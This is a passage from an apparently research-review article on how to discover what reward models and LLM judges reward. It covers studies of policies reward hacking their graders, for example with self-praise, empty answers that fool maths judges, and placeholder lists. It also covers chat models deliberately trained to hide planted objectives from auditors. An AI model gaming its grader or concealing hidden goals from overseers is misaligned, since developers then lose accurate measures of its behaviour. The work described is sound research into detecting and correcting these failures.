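The judge sees only the answers, so a researcher should look for its criteria there. The attribute comparisons in *JudgeProfile*, or the sparse autoencoders that Wedgwood and colleagues used, could help find what separates the new answers from the old ones, including changes that a person reading a few examples might miss.

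### Newer judges

All the models in Alazraki and colleagues' experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current judges may have different preferences, but judges from 2025 are still vulnerable to this kind of optimisation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores of a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the standard. They then trained policies with the smaller models as judges and checked the policies' answers with gpt-oss-120b.

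When the training judge gave a score immediately, most policies eventually reached its maximum of 9 while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, and had been trained to do so on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the policies scored well with both judges. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one policy had learned to produce text that both judges rated highly even though it didn't do what the user had asked. GPT-4.1, which had no role in training, rated this policy's creative writing above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

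A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers did not predict these results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached 0.88 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning reached 0.86. Training policies against the first judge lowered the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them, while training against the second raised them. Giving the first judge a rubric for each question raised its agreement to 0.90, but the policies still went wrong in the same way.

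These results also make a policy's habits harder to interpret, because a fully trained policy may have found a kind of answer that almost never occurs naturally. Such answers show that the judge can be fooled but are weak evidence of how it ranks normal ones. A preference for headings would affect everyday rankings much more, because plenty of ordinary answers have headings. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, probably when the policies found such answers. Answers from before that point are better evidence of a judge's ordinary preferences.

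A policy can also miss one of the judge's preferences, because it learns only from answers it produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict the first flaw a policy would exploit by multiplying how often the policy already produced a pattern by how often the judge accepted it.

### Scoring every one-word answer

For very short answers, a researcher can avoid this problem by scoring every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every possible one-token reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write, and the Llama 3 models have about 128,000 of them, while the Gemma models have about 256,000. This search needs no policy and is certain to find the highest and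 lowest scores.

Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The Gemma-based one scored "LOVE" highest, followed by "felicity", more versions of "love" and "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups.

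Christian and colleagues then changed the question to ask for the worst thing ever. If the reward models scored only how well a reply answers the question, the ranking of tokens should have reversed. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder" and evasive replies such as "depends". The models seem to score whether a reply is acceptable as well as whether it answers the question.

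More common words also tended to score higher, partly because positive words are more common in English. With positivity held constant, the effect of word frequency was statistically significant in only two of the ten models when the question asked for the best thing, and in eight when it asked for the worst.

Christian and colleagues compared reward models with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had 1.8 million votes on more than 7,000 people, things and ideas. On average, a reward model and the human ranking put about 64% of pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. People ranked the universe first, while the models' average rank for it was 320th. "Black people" was around 200th in the human ranking and around 6,600th in the models'.

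Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear mostly in rejected, unsafe answers in the training data, and that reward models therefore learn to penalize any mention of them. A longer search supports this, since "Jews" turned up in some of the lowest-scoring replies for both the greatest thing and the worst. The human comparison is less conclusive, because the website's users are not a representative sample and ranking one thing above another is a looser task than naming the greatest thing. A rater could also reasonably object to any ethnic group as an answer. Scoring the names of majority groups too would help separate a bias against minorities from a general caution about naming groups.

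Real answers are rarely one word long, and trying every longer reply is impossible, so Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts with placeholder text and keeps swapping tokens for ones that raise or lower the score. The highest-scoring replies it found were often ungrammatical, with emojis and formatting marks. The Gemma-based model that scored "LOVE" at 4.6 gave it 9.0 with bold markers around it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the bold version would beat the plain one about 99% of the time. This shows that formatting can strongly affect a reward model's score for a one-word reply, but the algorithm picked out this example because it scored so well, so the usual effect of bold text could be much smaller.

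### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" may arise partly because reward models inherit preferences from their base models, the language models that developers turn into reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences that vary with the base model. They used 54 versions of the greatest-thing and worst-thing questions and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

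When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for something bad. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

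The same difference exists in the base models, before any training on preferences. To measure it, Christian and colleagues used a result from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. If training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy reveals the reward it was trained on:

reward(answer) = λ ln(π₂(answer) / π₁(answer)) + constant

Here π₁ is the starting model, π₂ is the trained one and λ is the strength of the penalty. The constant can differ between questions, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The formula works for any two models, so it also gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, even though nobody trained Llama that way.

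On its own, the formula gives large values to fragments that neither model would ever write. A fragment with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that goes from 10% to 40% has only 1.4. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the fragment's score to almost nothing and gives the word 0.35. When they compared small versions of the two models on the greatest-thing question, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried, from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

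To see whether preference data removes the difference, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In a series of runs on a second dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed the gap. That was not enough for reward models based on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. A pair of reward models from other developers still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

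A developer can't learn everything a reward model rewards from its preference data, because some of its criteria come from the base model. One-word answers are a narrow test of those criteria, and a policy trained on a Llama-based reward model may not write noticeably more about freedom. But anyone who replaces the base model and keeps the preference data should test the new reward model separately.

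## Which preferences training finds when the answer is known

Alazraki and colleagues inferred from the answers their training produced that the judge rewards clear layout. However, they had no list of the judge's real preferences to check this against, and they could not tell how many other preferences their training had missed. Some researchers avoid this problem by planting a preference in the grader, or measuring its errors, before training begins.

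*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's bias and random noise. Reward hacking then means that training raises the average bias while true quality stays level or falls. In ordinary training nobody can measure these parts separately, so a rising score could mean better answers, more bias or both. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training set-up in which they know the bias because they added it.

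### One planted preference at a time

CHERRL has two LLM judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One scores an answer against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other checks for a single planted feature and returns 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The policy trains on the combination:

training score = rubric score + 0.5 × feature score

The planted feature is certain words, a tone (such as blessing the user), self-praise or a fixed format. The rubric score serves as the measure of true quality. It comes from another LLM judge, but when two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, their scores differed from it by an average of 0.095.

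The policy, Qwen3-4B, learns through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that reinforces or discourages each answer according to its advantage within a group of answers to the same question:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the policy writes eight answers that all get 0.6 from the rubric, and one of them contains a favoured word. That answer scores 1.1 and has an advantage of about 2.5, while the other seven have about −0.35. If none of the eight contains the word, or all of them do, the planted preference has no effect on the update. A policy can therefore learn a preference only if it already produces the favoured feature in some answers and not in others.

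Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation by tracking the average gap between the training score and the rubric score, and how common the feature is among answers with a training score of at least 0.99. Exploitation starts at the first step where both measures, smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers earn the bonus. Because any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common starting step. The rule doesn't require the rubric score to fall, so exploitation can start while answers are still improving.

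The table shows the onset for each setting. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in other answers during the first 60 steps.

| Planted preference | Onset, instruction-following | Odds ratio | Onset, health questions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Tone | Never | – | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | Never | – |
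| Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | Step 460 | 0.57 |

The policy trained on health questions exploited the tone bonus sooner than any other bonus, but the policy trained on instruction-following tasks did not exploit it within a run of normal length. Someone who had trained only the second policy would have seen no sign that its grader rewarded tone.

Exploitation also made the policies worse at the task. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Arena-Hard, which itself uses an LLM judge, showed much less damage in some runs. Wang and colleagues suspect its judge shares some of the planted preferences.

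### Why some preferences surface early

Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's discoverability, meaning how soon the policy finds it, from its exploitability, meaning how quickly the habit spreads afterwards.

They argue that the policy discovers a feature sooner if it is more common in good answers than in others. If 10% of good answers and 17% of the others contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.54. Training that rewards good answers will reduce self-praise at first, even though the planted bonus favours it. If a feature's odds ratio is above 1, rewarding good answers also makes the feature more common.

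The onsets fit this explanation fairly well. Within each of the two tasks, a higher odds ratio always goes with an earlier onset. But there are only three onsets per task, and further runs with smaller and larger bonuses fit less well. Over the first 30 steps of those runs, the format feature had odds ratios between 0.93 and 1.07 on instruction-following, while the favoured words had odds ratios between 0.77 and 0.81 on health questions. Under this explanation, the policy should have found the format first, but it found the words at steps 70 to 133 and the format at steps 262 to 316. The difference between the tasks may explain some of this.

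The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. A feature could appear mostly in good answers and still occur in only one answer in ten thousand. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains why the policy never found the bonus in two of the settings, since people seldom bless the reader when following an instruction and seldom answer medical questions in a rigid format.

How readily training exploits a preference seems to depend on how hard the preferred feature is to produce. In most runs the habit spread rapidly once it started, but the format habit took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A stronger model might produce the format easily, so these habits may not start in the same order in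 larger policies.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues include the frequency of a feature in their prediction. Their LLM judges check whether a policy's answer to a maths problem matches the correct one. The flaws in these judges are real, since several of them accept empty or formulaic answers that contain no solution. Lyu and colleagues took 14 patterns of this kind and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them, and how often the starting policy produced them. A pattern's exposure is the number of undeserved rewards it can be expected to earn in each training step:

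exposure = answers per step × share with the pattern × share of those wrongly accepted

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them follow one pattern and the judge accepts 61% of those, the pattern receives 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or 3.1 rewards per step. If 0.5% follow another pattern and the judge accepts 90% of those, it receives 1.2. The policy should exploit the more frequent pattern first, even though the judge accepts the other one at a higher rate. Two of the runs came close to these numbers, and in both the more frequent pattern was the first to increase sharply, at steps 50 and 60.

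Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, followed any of the patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the policy on data that contained the patterns at different rates. They chose these rates without regard to how readily the judges accepted each pattern, and recorded each exposure score before training.

Policies exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12. It had the highest acceptance rate in 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in 2. Those 12 runs share three starting policies, so they aren't fully independent. But the first pattern exploited also had the highest exposure in six more runs with separate starting policies. Lyu and colleagues designed these six so that either the acceptance rate or the frequency alone would give the wrong prediction.

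The acceptance rate is still useful for predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. It separated exploited patterns from the rest almost as well as exposure did (AUC 0.937 vs. 0.974).

Among runs whose policies had been given the patterns, exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. This may be because GRPO gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are rewarded. In a group of eight, the advantage is about 2.5 if only one answer is rewarded and about 0.5 for each rewarded answer if six are. On easy problems, most answers are correct and earn the reward, so an empty answer that fools the judge gains little. On hard problems, it may be the only rewarded answer in its group. In these runs, an answer that fooled the judge had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones. The hard and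 easy problems also came from different sources, which might account for some of the difference.

Exposure predicts only the first exploitation, because the advantage of each pattern changes as training continues. Once most answers follow a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the group average approaches 0.61. A pattern accepted 90% of the time then has an advantage over the dominant one, if the policy still produces it. In one of the two runs close to the worked example, the second pattern began to spread quickly 20 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

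These results come from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. The six extra runs used less than 4%. Larger policies might also find tricks outside the 14 patterns.

### When training finds nothing

If a policy's score rises when it takes up a habit, that is evidence that the grader rewards the habit or something that goes with it. The grader may also reward habits that the policy never takes up. One of Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted a kind of empty answer on 63% of problems. When they trained a policy on this judge without first planting the patterns, it produced only 5 such answers out of 76,800 and exploited none of them.

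As one pattern takes over, it can also keep training from finding others, because the policy produces fewer examples of them and so has less chance to learn from them. For two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the dominant pattern and repeated the training. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later than it had exploited the original one in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

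When training finds no preference, the result is more informative if the policy had a real chance of finding one. Policies with planted patterns never exploited xVerify, which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. A researcher who suspects that a judge rewards self-praise could similarly fine-tune a policy to praise itself occasionally, choose questions on which high scores are rare, and see whether self-praise becomes more frequent during training.

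Even when training finds a preference, it can be hard to name. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the answers, scores and rubrics from a CHERRL run without knowing the planted preference. The better of its two versions dated the six onsets with an average error of 20 steps. The agent's descriptions were less reliable. One version dated the start of self-praise on health questions to within a step but called it a format template, and it described the planted tone as inflated length. A developer relying on those descriptions would have tried to correct the wrong preference.

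### A stronger judge as the yardstick

When no flaw has been planted, a researcher can compare the training judge with a stronger one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Qwen3-8B's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The paper calls GPT-4o mini the proxy judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much to run, the gold judge.

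Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

The gold judge has its own biases, so Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap between the two scores. They rely on the scores moving in opposite directions, because a judge that is always too harsh by the same amount would not give lower scores as answers improved. The gold score could still fall if the gold judge became harsher as the policy's style changed, but the answers make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but contained little information. All the late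 science answers also reached the length limit, so some of the fall in the gold score may be due to answers being cut off.

Another result suggests that the policy had been exploiting particular rubric items. Yang and colleagues left out a random half of the items at each training step, which makes a trick that satisfies one item less reliable. This raised the average gold score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The peak scores changed much less.

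The comparison can show that something is wrong even when no one knows what to look for. But it can't reveal a preference that both judges share, and it doesn't identify the feature that causes the gap. Yang and colleagues had to read the answers to find the headings and placeholder lists.

### Can investigators recover a planted objective?

Other researchers plant hidden objectives in chat models rather than graders, and test whether investigators can find them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a chat model 52 false beliefs about what reward models, a kind of grader, prefer. One was that they prefer recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong. The model was then trained to hide these beliefs. Three of four teams of human investigators discovered the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

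In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared an open replica of this model with its base model on ordinary web text and listed the tokens that the replica consistently rated as more likely. The list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and several chemical elements, and they could connect its tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The word "chocolate" gives an investigator a topic to ask about, but it doesn't show whether reward models are supposed to like or dislike chocolate. Some connections are loose. For example, "math" counts towards a belief that reward models like answers that reassure users that maths can be difficult. Somebody without the list of beliefs would probably have recovered fewer.

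AuditBench allows broader comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 chat models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting to it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generates varied passages for the model to continue.

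The agent's success depended heavily on the behaviour. Using conversation alone, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Its success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess.

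Narrow preferences can be even harder to find. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls in one small chat model and for Fanta in another. Two investigator agents found these preferences in only 13% to 37% of sessions. The researchers then trained a small add-on that made the original model imitate the altered one. The add-on couldn't reproduce every difference between the two models, so it mostly learned the strongest consistent one, which exaggerated the preference. The agents then found it in 30% to 100% of sessions.

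These success rates mean little unless the investigator can also recognise a model that has no hidden preference. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor read answers from an unaltered Llama model and correctly concluded only about half the time that it had no hidden quirk. The false alarms were mainly vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model. An audit of an LLM judge could make the same mistake by reporting a preference for "helpful, well-organised answers".

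The list of planted behaviours can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only seven passed, so if an investigator misses the behaviour in one of the other six, it may have been too weak to find.

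Planting a behaviour can also change the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 models with hidden decision rules and planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The logit lens, a tool that translates internal activations into likely words, became better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities improved most. Damage from the original training had probably made those rules harder to read. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces. An audit's success rate on planted flaws could therefore be lower or higher than its success rate on flaws that arise naturally.

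## Changing one property of an answer to test a suspected criterion

Fitted weights, learned rubrics and trained policies suggest properties that a grader may reward. A counterfactual rewrite tests one of these properties directly. It is a copy of an answer with only that property changed. If the grader scores the copy differently, the changed property is the likely cause. The property can also be a label, such as an author's name or a date, attached to an unchanged answer.

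### Adding and removing a property

The usual test starts with two answers to the same question and has four steps:

1. A person or a language model proposes a property that the higher-scored answer has and the lower-scored one lacks.
2. A rewriting model adds the property to the lower-scored answer.
3. The rewriting model removes the property from the higher-scored answer.
4. The grader scores both rewrites. If it rewards the property, the answer that gained it should score higher than before, and the answer that lost it should score lower.

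*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small reward model. The question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed property was answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scored answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The higher-scored answer already opened with a direct answer, and moving that to the end of the explanation lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the more direct version would win about 94% of the time in the first case and 79% in the second.

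The second change is better evidence because it kept the same facts and mostly changed their order. The first change added a sentence to the lower-scored answer, which had confusingly suggested that cattle might have wings, so it made the answer clearer and more accurate as well as more direct.

### Rewriting twice

Models often change more than instructed when they rewrite text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever property it is supposed to change. They demonstrated the problem on film reviews by changing whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The table shows how one review changes over two rewrites.

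| Version | First word | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewritten to start with a consonant | Great | None | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again to start with a vowel | It | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the first rewrite with the second, which is a rewrite of the first, shows no effect, because GPT-4o removed the typos from both. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate a property's effect by comparing only the two rewrites.

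In a test that added more and more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must be the same whether it is adding or removing the property, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the property. Typo correction probably satisfies both assumptions. Changing the level of detail is less likely to, because the rewriter tends to lengthen the answer when it adds detail and shorten it when it removes detail, and a second rewrite wouldn't cancel that difference.

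For real reward models, simply comparing longer answers with shorter ones gave much larger length effects than the corrected method of rewriting twice. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons. This probably doesn't explain all of the bias, since Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five strong reward models.

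### Searching for biases in a reward model

This method requires a candidate property to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to propose properties that might bias Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. They counted a property as a bias if the reward model preferred answers with it and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred answers without it.

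The search begins with a language model that reads several answers to a question, along with their scores, and suggests properties that are more common in the high-scoring ones. To test each property, a rewriter model produces two versions of the same answer, one with the property and one without, so a side effect such as typo correction should affect both. The search keeps the properties that best combine a high reward with the judge's disapproval, and a language model writes variations on them for the next round. The final tests use rewriters from three developers, because different models are less likely to share side effects.

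The table shows how the search reached its strangest result, on questions about the assistant's political opinions.

| Round | Proposed property | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

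The search took this path because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. A researcher probably wouldn't have put triple spaces on a list of attributes to check.

The search produced 17 candidate biases across 7 of 20 topics, and 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on new questions. One candidate, on questions about made-up events, was quoting a named official without a citation. This led Wang and colleagues to test invented details more generally. Adding plausible false details to answers about these events raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the false version only 16% of the time. This bias is probably more dangerous than the one for triple spaces, because language models often invent details and almost never triple their spaces, so a policy is far more likely to exploit it.

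Some preferences depended on the topic. Skywork-V2-8B favoured bold text on a broad mix of questions, but it favoured lists only when the user wanted a how-to guide. A test on mixed questions could therefore miss a strong preference on one kind of question.

The search can also miss biases. When Wang and colleagues planted three preferences in a reward model, the first round was most likely to suggest a planted preference if the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the property. Later rounds can reach rarer properties, as they did with the spaces, but only by varying an earlier suggestion.

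Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for wrongly scored answers without naming any properties. To find good answers that a reward model scores too low, they take a policy that writes good answers and, at each step, choose the likely next token that the reward model scores lowest. Their method found both good answers with low scores and bad answers with high scores, whereas rewriting answers according to a list of attributes found bad answers with high scores but few good answers with low ones. The drawback is that somebody still has to work out what the examples have in common.

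### Searching for biases in an LLM judge

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, look for biases in prompted LLM judges by studying their mistakes. They start with a library of seven known biases and pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Each round has five steps:

1. A stronger model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to show one of the biases in the library.
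2. The judge picks an answer and explains its choice. If it picks the worse answer, it also has to explain its reasoning in more depth.
3. The teacher reads the mistakes and explanations and names biases that could account for them.
4. The teacher compares the new biases with one another and with the library, and merges those that overlap.
5. For each remaining bias, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench, where correctness is objective. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the library.

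Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds on each of seven small open models. The number of biases they validated ranged from 14 for Qwen3-8B to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Examples include overvaluing new or unusual information and preferring answers that match the source text exactly. On average, the validated biases raised the judges' error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points.

The number of validated biases is weaker evidence than the rise in errors. Any increase in the error rate is enough to validate a bias, so some biases with no effect could pass by chance. The test also compares a rewritten answer with an original one, so if the teacher's rewriting makes answers more polished, every proposed bias will seem to work. Asking the teacher to rewrite the answers without adding a bias would show how much of the increase comes from rewriting alone.

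Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations. Rewriting could accidentally correct a wrong answer, but the share of pairs in which both answers matched rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%. The check on length is less convincing. On RewardBench, another benchmark for graders, rewriting raised the Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and cutting the rewritten answers back to their original length lowered it to 27.9%. Mistral's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the main cause because some of the increase remained, but most of it disappeared. Cutting off the end of an answer also makes it worse, so length probably contributes less than these figures suggest.

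Biases found in a small judge can mislead larger ones. Lai and colleagues used ten biases from Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder version of JudgeBench. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer on it 74.7% of the time. They kept only rewrites that had led another model, Qwen3-32B, to choose wrongly in both answer orders, so this figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-4o errs on ordinary answers. The best of the five judges they tested, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was wrong 20.4% of the time.

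### Training a model to explain scores

RewardExplainer uses the results of rewrite tests to train an explainer, a language model that is given two answers and the reward model's preference between them, and writes short explanations of that preference. The paper first fine-tunes the explainer on explanations from GPT-4o. It then samples several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs and tests them by adding the property each one named to one answer and removing it from the other. Explanations for which both scores moved in the expected direction become preferred examples, and an equal number of the remaining explanations become rejected examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the explainer to make the preferred explanations more likely relative to the rejected ones.

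The table shows results for one target, the reward model FsfairX, on 300 new pairs with three explanations each. Contrastive Explanations is an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

| Source of explanations | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered the score | Both | Explanation identified the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Explanations | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
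| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B before DPO | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after DPO | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

DPO clearly helped, and it also helped with two other reward models and two other explainers. But more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test, even though any movement in the right direction counted as a pass. For the other two reward models, the best explainers passed both tests 41% and 45% of the time. A developer should therefore test each explanation before acting on it.

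The last column looks much better because it measures something easier. A separate language model reads the explanation and both answers, then picks the answer that fits the explanation better. Its pick is correct if the reward model preferred the same answer. An explanation can do well by describing any real difference between the two answers, including one that had no effect on the score. The explainer also knew which answer had won, so 91.6% does not estimate how well its explanations would predict the reward model's preferences on new pairs.

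Some explanations may have failed because of the rewriting. Adding a behaviour to a finished answer can make it clumsy, and a lower score for clumsiness would hide a real preference for the behaviour. This may be why GPT-4o's explanations passed the adding test less than half the time, which is worse than if the scores had changed at random. The passes were not just luck, however, since 78% of the GPT-4o explanations that passed the adding test also passed the removal test.

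One pair of answers addressed the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. The higher-scored answer worked through several steps and reached 24, while the lower-scored one gave 4 without any working. Adding steps to the second answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the first lowered its score by 3.6, so visible working passed both tests as an explanation for the scores. The reward model was rewarding working even though it led to a wrong answer. Restating the equation also passed both tests, but it changed the scores by only 0.7 and 0.5, so the size of the change matters as well as its direction.

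### Removing a bias

He et al. also tried to remove the biases they found. In a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspected biases, including padding, formal wording and assertiveness. For example, changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy" makes an answer more assertive without adding information.

For each bias, they took pairs with a known better answer and had GPT-4o add the bias to the worse one. They then retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer, using equal amounts of this targeted data and ordinary preference data. They retrained a comparison model on the same total amount of data, all of it ordinary. Each cell below gives accuracy for the original model, the one retrained on ordinary data and the one retrained on targeted data.

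| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to biases. Ordinary data alone accounted for more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench for all three reward models. The targeted data made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, but did little for the Skywork model, which started with the best scores. General accuracy, measured on JudgeBench, changed by less than two points.

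Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit a reward model without retraining it. The last step of a typical reward model multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a list of weights, w, and adds up the results. For an attribute such as length, BiasReducer estimates the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and then reduces the weights in that direction:

w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

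λ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose h has two numbers, one tracking length and the other detail, with weights of 2 and 1. If C is (1, 0), a full edit (λ = 1) gives weights of 0 and 1, which removes the reward for length and keeps the reward for detail. But if longer answers are usually more detailed, C might be (1, 1), and the same edit gives 0.5 and −0.5, so the reward model would still reward length and would now penalise detail. BiasReducer limits this kind of damage by choosing λ so that accuracy on held-out preference data falls by no more than a set amount.

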